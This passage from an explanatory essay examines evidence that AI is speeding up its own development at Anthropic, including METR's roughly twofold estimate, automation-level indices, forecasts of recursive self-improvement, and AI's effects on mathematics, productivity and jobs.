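The result depends partly on models the public has never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had shortly before published an estimate of 1.7 in the technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models.

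Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that the internal models make it much harder to argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with its Mythos model, and that the underlying pace never changed. With public models alone, one could still argue this.

Other choices of data and method give quite different answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the alternatives in the last two rows of this table.

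| Estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| Range from different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from other developers included | 1.4 |

The bottom of that range would mean that Anthropic had hardly sped up. Judging by the figure of 1.4, the field as a whole accelerated less than Anthropic did, perhaps because Anthropic was gaining on its competitors. But the comparison is probably uneven, since METR had special access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and other companies have unreleased models too.

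METR also gave reasons why its estimate might be too high. The index contains tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at ordinary work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. But the earlier period already included the first reasoning models, so at least part of Anthropic's speedup seems to be in addition to the change that Epoch AI found.

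### Evidence the public cannot see

METR had submitted about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could say that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it, but readers of the public version have to trust METR's judgement on many of the most important points.

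Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

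This is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but the secrecy still weakens the evidence. METR wrote that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, and its researchers disagreed about some of them. However, METR does not seem to have found what it hoped or expected to find. Its team had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI would make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026.

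### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's speedup. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and AI's share grew over the following year.

Anthropic's staff told METR that research was going faster mainly because people were using AI as an assistant, and much less because AI was making discoveries by itself. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon become more important.

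The employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure staff had given a few months earlier for Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

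People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a 2025 METR trial, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They thought AI had cut their working time by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so this result is a poor guide to how useful AI is now, but it is still a good reason to distrust polls about how much AI helps.

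In May, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of a survey that Anthropic had used to assess the risks of its models. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the 80% estimate wrongly attributes the effect of extra computing power to AI. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test them.

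Tadepalli illustrates this with a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of research labour and the company doubles its research computing to match, progress becomes twice as fast. The extra labour alone would make it about 1.46 times as fast, and the extra computing alone about 1.37 times. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that fraction to METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share was below half.

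The objection is good, but its importance partly depends on what we want to know. If Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused the whole gain. Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for judging whether AI could keep accelerating its own development, because a software loop on a fixed number of chips would not get that extra computing. The acceleration at Anthropic happened while the company was adding chips, so it can't show how fast AI would improve without more chips.

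### What Anthropic measures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published earlier in the year, reports that the company is handing more and more of AI development to AI, but that no system can yet design and develop its successor without people. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company introduced its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025.

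The amount of code each engineer added stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. By then each engineer was adding about eight times as much code as in 2024, though Anthropic warned that this overstates the gain in productivity. If METR is right, the eightfold increase in code came with only about a twofold increase in the pace of progress.

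*RSI Is the New AGI* also reports that in April 2026 Anthropic used AI to ship more than 800 fixes to the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, cutting errors a thousandfold. Engineers estimated that the fixes would have taken people four years without AI. This is impressive engineering, but the company did not necessarily save four years of work, because some of the fixes might not have been worth making without AI.

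Anthropic also tests each new model on a small piece of AI research. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and must make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Audience Intelligence's *The Research Loop* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, while Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The task suits AI well because it has a clear goal and produces results quickly. Deciding which large experiment a company should use its computing power for is much harder to test.

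In September, Anthropic published a broader set of figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One is an index of how far AI has taken over AI research and development. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does all the work by itself. At AL4, AI leads the work and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it.

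Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the measured work by August, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but had not reached AL5 in any area. About 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. For the pace to double, AI must also be helping people with much of the remaining work, which fits what the staff told METR.

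The share rose quickly. Benjamin Todd, in a forecast that Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But a trend based on a few months of data could easily change, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. There is also no standard way to measure such shares, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate work that AI produced.

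In its August 2026 risk report, described by Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that AI had doubled the overall pace. It had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests were getting too easy for the models.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

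Less information is available about other developers. An OpenAI chart discussed by Willison (2026) shows the AI use of the company's median researcher rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August, which would come to $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI presumably thinks the help is worth the money, but the chart doesn't show how much it speeds up research.

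### A faster pace or a rising one?

Even if AI has doubled the pace of its own development, the pace might now stay where it is. Suppose a company makes one unit of progress a year and then doubles its pace. The table shows its total progress if the pace doubles only once, if it doubles again every year, and if it doubles after every two units of progress.

| Time since the first doubling | No doubling | One doubling | Pace doubles every year | Pace doubles after every two units |
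|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 years | 2 | 4 | 6 | infinite |
| 3 years | 3 | 6 | 14 | infinite |
| 5 years | 5 | 10 | 62 | infinite |

The last column shows a runaway loop like the one in Yudkowsky's 1996 example, with each stage taking half as long as the one before. After one year, a company on this path has made exactly as much progress as one whose pace doubled once and then stayed constant. METR's main estimate compares a single year with the years before it, so it would be the same in both cases.

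The speed of AI development could double once and then level off if AI became good at writing code but no better at the rest of research, which would then limit further gains.

Some evidence suggests that the pace is still rising. Within about two months, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its technical report on Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the one on Haiku 5.5, and METR estimated 1.9 times. If progress were still accelerating, adding newer models would raise the estimate like this. But METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers all three estimates, so the increase could be noise, or a single earlier change that took time to show up in the data.

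Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no important limit on algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, so it thought there was a significant risk of faster acceleration. But it was not confident of this, because its view of the possible limits had changed several times during the study. Anthropic removed the analysis of these limits from the public version, so this is the hardest of METR's conclusions to assess.

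### Is the loop strong enough?

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Yudkowsky's chain reaction continues only if each improvement sets off at least one more of similar size. Naam's estimate would mean that each one now sets off only 0.1 to 0.2 of another. An improvement and all those that follow from it would then add up to 1.11 to 1.25 times the original gain. AI would amplify the progress that people make, but the process would die down without them.

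Naam's estimate came before METR's report, but the two don't necessarily conflict. METR estimated how much faster research goes with AI than without it. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much each further improvement in AI adds to that speed. If a tool doubled the pace of research once and never raised it again, METR would measure a large speedup, but the tool would not sustain the loop.

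The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress is becoming more expensive. Progress can still accelerate if companies spend more. If the cost of a unit doubles in a year while a company's budget triples, the company makes 1.5 times as much progress as the year before. But if the budget then stopped growing and the cost doubled again, the company would make half as much progress the next year.

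Revenue growth at the leading AI companies has accelerated so far. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. More revenue pays for more computing, which helps to produce better models.

But Todd points out that total revenue growth can speed up even if no single company's growth does. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined rate moved towards Anthropic's. For example, if a company with three-quarters of the revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and a company with the rest grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows about 5.1-fold in the first year and 6.7-fold in the second. Revenue would show real acceleration only if Anthropic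 kept up its pace once it dominated the total.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects that AI will soon speed up its own development much more. In an essay of 13 November 2026, he argued that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI quickly went from being a useful assistant to proving famous conjectures. Buntz, in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, quotes him as saying that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is "only a couple of years away", and possibly only months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*.

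The comparison works best for the parts of AI research that have a quick and clear test. A computer can check a proof or measure whether new training code runs faster. Claude's speedup on Anthropic's code-speed test rose from 3-fold to 52-fold in less than a year, which is the kind of rapid gain Patel has in mind. That gain is also a reason not to assume that the loop will stay as weak as Naam estimated, since his figure describes AI that mostly assists people.

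The comparison is weaker where an idea needs a large experiment. A mathematician can test a proof by thinking about it, but an AI researcher may have to train a model for weeks to learn whether a method works at full scale. By Greenblatt's rough formula, if AI multiplied research labour by 100 while research computing stayed the same, progress would become about 13 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if the shortage of computing restricted research more than the formula assumes.

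Patel could therefore be right that AI will soon match the best researchers, and Naam could also be right that the loop cannot sustain itself. If both are right, progress would become much faster, perhaps within a few years, and then depend again on how fast companies could add computing power.

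## Is AI changing the wider world faster than earlier technologies did?

AI is changing mathematics far faster than earlier technologies did. People have also adopted AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. But the recent rise in US productivity is smaller than the one during the computer boom of the late 1990s, and most of it seems to have causes that predate today's AI.

### Mathematics

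In mid-2025, the big news about AI and mathematics was that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Users of Lean, a program that checks every logical step, verified the proof.

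djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 in the six months before December 2026. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the record for one year was four. A rate of 32 in six months is 16 times that record and at least 68 times the average for those 34 years.

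Counting mentions avoids one weakness of Kurzweil's milestones, because nobody has to judge which results are important. But the list has only 100 problems. At the same pace, the other 68 would last about 13 months, so the count will have to slow down soon, however good AI becomes.

djbinder found no evidence that AI mostly refutes conjectures by searching for a single case where they fail. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, such counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

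The largest batch of results came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published work on 372 open problems. The company had given its AI about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The AI fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of all the problems it tried. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

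Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a public list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", or five or six a month. Some had been solved earlier, but people had only just found or checked the solutions. OpenAI's agents solved 372 maths problems in weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The comparison is rough because the two sets of problems differ in difficulty.

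The speed also surprised forecasters. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof was announced, forecasters still expected it in 2035. This nine-year error somewhat supports Vinge's view that progress would become hard to foresee, although it concerns only one problem.

So far, these results have had little effect outside mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation engineers use constantly to process signals, but the improvement is too small to matter in practice. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson nonetheless says he has no doubt that some of the ideas will prove useful once mathematicians understand them.

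Understanding may now advance more slowly than problem-solving. In September, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in 88 hours. Afterward, 28 Fields Medal winners signed an open letter warning that AI companies were using open problems as tests and might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. More than 8,000 colleagues have since added their names. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* adds that mathematicians used to invent new conjectures while struggling with old ones, so quick solutions could leave the field short of good problems.

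This is a serious worry if people still have to understand and apply the proofs themselves, but Aaronson points out that they could also leave that work to AI. Either way, counting solved problems measures only the part of mathematics that a computer can check.

### Science that needs experiments

In most sciences, researchers cannot check an idea by computer alone. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. If a scientist works 40 hours a week and spends the saved time on more of the same work, research goes about 1.2 times as fast, which is a useful gain but far smaller than the one in mathematics.

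Even this gain may not speed up discovery by the same amount. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. We would expect this from weak-link models of growth.

Physics has the same difficulty. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity despite using 400 million tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result in the October release took 1 to 20 million tokens. Even if AI had produced a plausible theory, physicists would have needed experiments to choose between it and its rivals.

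Theoretical computer science, by contrast, relies on proof, and AI has produced a series of major results there too. So far, the pace seems to depend more on how quickly someone can tell whether an answer is right than on how hard the subject is for people.

### Productivity and investment

Productivity has picked up in the United States. Output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In that quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%. Output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% while hours worked barely changed, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

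Figures for single quarters are unreliable. The Bureau had just revised its second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%, so the longer averages in the table are better evidence. The last row is calculated from the growth rates, and the figures for the computer boom are approximate.

| | Computer boom, 1995–2004 | Since late 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth in the preceding period | 1.5% a year | 1.5% a year |
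| Productivity growth in this period | nearly 3% a year | 2.2% a year |
| Output per hour at the end, compared with the earlier trend | 14% higher | 5% higher so far |

The present rise is therefore about half as large as the one computers helped bring about. It also began too early for AI to explain all of it, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, almost three years into the period. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the US Federal Reserve, also finds that the pickup mostly predates the new technology and that AI's effect on total productivity still appears small.

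The productivity figures are good evidence that an explosion has not yet reached the economy, since growth of 2.2% a year takes about 32 years to double output per hour. The small effect so far is not strong evidence against AI's importance, because it is still early. Four years after IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, US productivity growth had not picked up either. Carollo and colleagues expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

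Investment has responded much faster. According to Carollo and colleagues, US spending on data centres has climbed sharply and pushed up the prices of memory chips and other equipment enough to raise overall inflation. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) notes that lower housing investment has so far offset some of the effect on interest rates.

The US economy in 2000 shows why spending should be distinguished from productivity. Output grew 4.1% that year, inflation was 3.4%, and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates three times. Ya Libnan's *That Y2K feeling* (2026) quotes Alan Greenspan, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, warning that faster productivity growth could raise demand more than supply. When investors expect higher profits, share prices rise, and people spend some of their new wealth before companies can produce more.

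The stock market peaked in March 2000, and a recession followed in 2001, partly because companies had laid fibre-optic cable and built other internet equipment years before anyone needed it. Productivity kept growing quickly through the recession. A boom or crash in AI spending is therefore weak evidence of whether AI has made the economy more productive.

Kevin Warsh, the current chairman, is more optimistic than many of his colleagues. Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, reports that he suggested AI could "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average. Many growth models rely on the same mechanism. The best evidence for it so far comes from mathematics, but the additional ideas would have to become products and working methods before they could raise productivity.

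### Users, companies and jobs

AI has spread quickly. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by August 2024. Overall use had spread faster than that of the personal computer or the internet, measured from each technology's first mass-market product.

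AI use at work has spread only about as fast as the personal computer did. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Computers did not reach half of American workers until the late 1990s, but workers who had one probably used it far more often than a few times a year.

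AI has spread faster partly because it is easier to get, regardless of how useful it is. A family had to buy a computer, and in the 1990s it also needed a modem and an internet subscription to go online. A chatbot runs on the phone or computer that people already own, and the basic version is free. User growth has since slowed. ChatGPT went from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to over 800 million in October 2025, an eightfold rise in about two years, but OpenAI's total a year later was only about 50% higher. User growth has to slow as a product runs out of new people to reach, though AI use could keep growing because one person can run any number of AI agents.

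Companies have been slower to adopt AI, and slower still to benefit from it. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on operating profit, no more than in its previous survey.

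AI may already be reducing the number of white-collar jobs. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer of these jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

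The timing makes it hard to blame AI for the whole gap. In April 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and could not do most office jobs. Companies also had other reasons to stop hiring, since they had hired heavily after the pandemic and interest rates had risen. Carollo and colleagues find small and mixed effects on employment, mostly among early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations.

Even if AI caused the entire gap, the economic effect would be modest. The missing jobs equal about 1% of US employment, so if AI now did all of that work, output per worker would be about 1% higher, a gain spread over more than three years. The effect would be much larger for the people who could not find a first job.

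### Who says the singularity has arrived?

Technology leaders have nevertheless announced the singularity several times, and they have meant different things by it. The table matches each claim with the earlier definition it most resembles.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | the takeoff has started | Kurzweil's gradual acceleration, with an early form of Good's loop |
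| January 2026 | Elon Musk, xAI | "very early stages" | unclear, perhaps Kurzweil's |
| May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | humanity is in the "foothills" | unclear |
| July 2026 | Sam Altman | we are now in it | Good's self-improving machines |
| November 2026 | Elon Musk | superintelligence is here | Vinge's superhuman minds |

Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) describes the mildest version of the singularity. He wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon", but expected a smooth curve on which wonders soon become routine, and thought that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. That continuity is hard to reconcile with Ulam's idea that human affairs could not continue as before. Altman called AI tools that help AI researchers a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement. He also made some testable predictions. He expected AI to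 find new insights in 2026, which it has done in mathematics, and thought robots might do useful tasks in the real world in 2027.

His July 2026 claim is stronger because it concerns machines that improve themselves. The relevant evidence is research inside AI companies. Proving famous theorems is relevant only if the same abilities help AI build better AI. Yudkowsky thinks they will, because the methods should work on any problem with a clear test, and some AI research has one.

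Musk made his first claim in reaction to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to Fortune (2026), he added that people were using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. The remark suggests he was thinking of a very long period of growth, but bots talking to one another are not evidence for any of the earlier predictions. Hassabis spoke only of foothills, which implies that most of the change is still to come. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* also quotes Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips behind the boom, dismissing the talk as "made up".

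In November, Musk responded to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by writing that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcoming everyone to the singularity. He did not say which model he meant or present any specific evidence, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied the same day. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports his objection that no car can yet drive itself everywhere in all conditions, even though companies have billions of hours of training data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots cannot come close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

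Other users replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Both replies have some merit. A teenager starts driving lessons with years of experience in seeing and moving, and many human drivers would also fail a test that required driving in all conditions.

LeCun is right that AI does not exceed people at everything, so Musk's claim is false if superintelligence means superiority in every field. But LeCun's examples are a weaker objection to Good's prediction, because Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers intellectual activities, and a machine could design a better AI without being able to drive or tidy a room. The limitations of robots would matter more once further improvements in AI required new factories and power stations.

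### Would an explosion look any different?

In Noahpinion, Noah Smith asks whether people could tell an intelligence explosion from the progress they already see. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no human mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts this as an explosion. He expects that at the present steady pace, AI will surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

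A simple example supports Smith's doubt. Suppose the difficulty of open problems follows a bell curve, and AI's ability rises by one standard deviation every six months. If AI can solve 2% of the problems at the start, it can solve 16% after six months, 50% after a year, 84% after eighteen months and 98% after two years. The middle year would feel like an explosion to mathematicians, even though AI's ability rose at a constant pace. The 2026 surge in mathematics could have happened this way.

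Over a longer period, steadily improving AI should reach the necessary level in one field after another at a fairly even rate. In an explosion, the time between one field and the next would shrink, at least for work that needs no experiments or robots.

If investors lost confidence, as they did in 2000, the fall in investment would provide another test. Steady progress that depends on ever larger budgets would slow, while a self-sustaining software loop would keep speeding up for a time on the chips companies already had.
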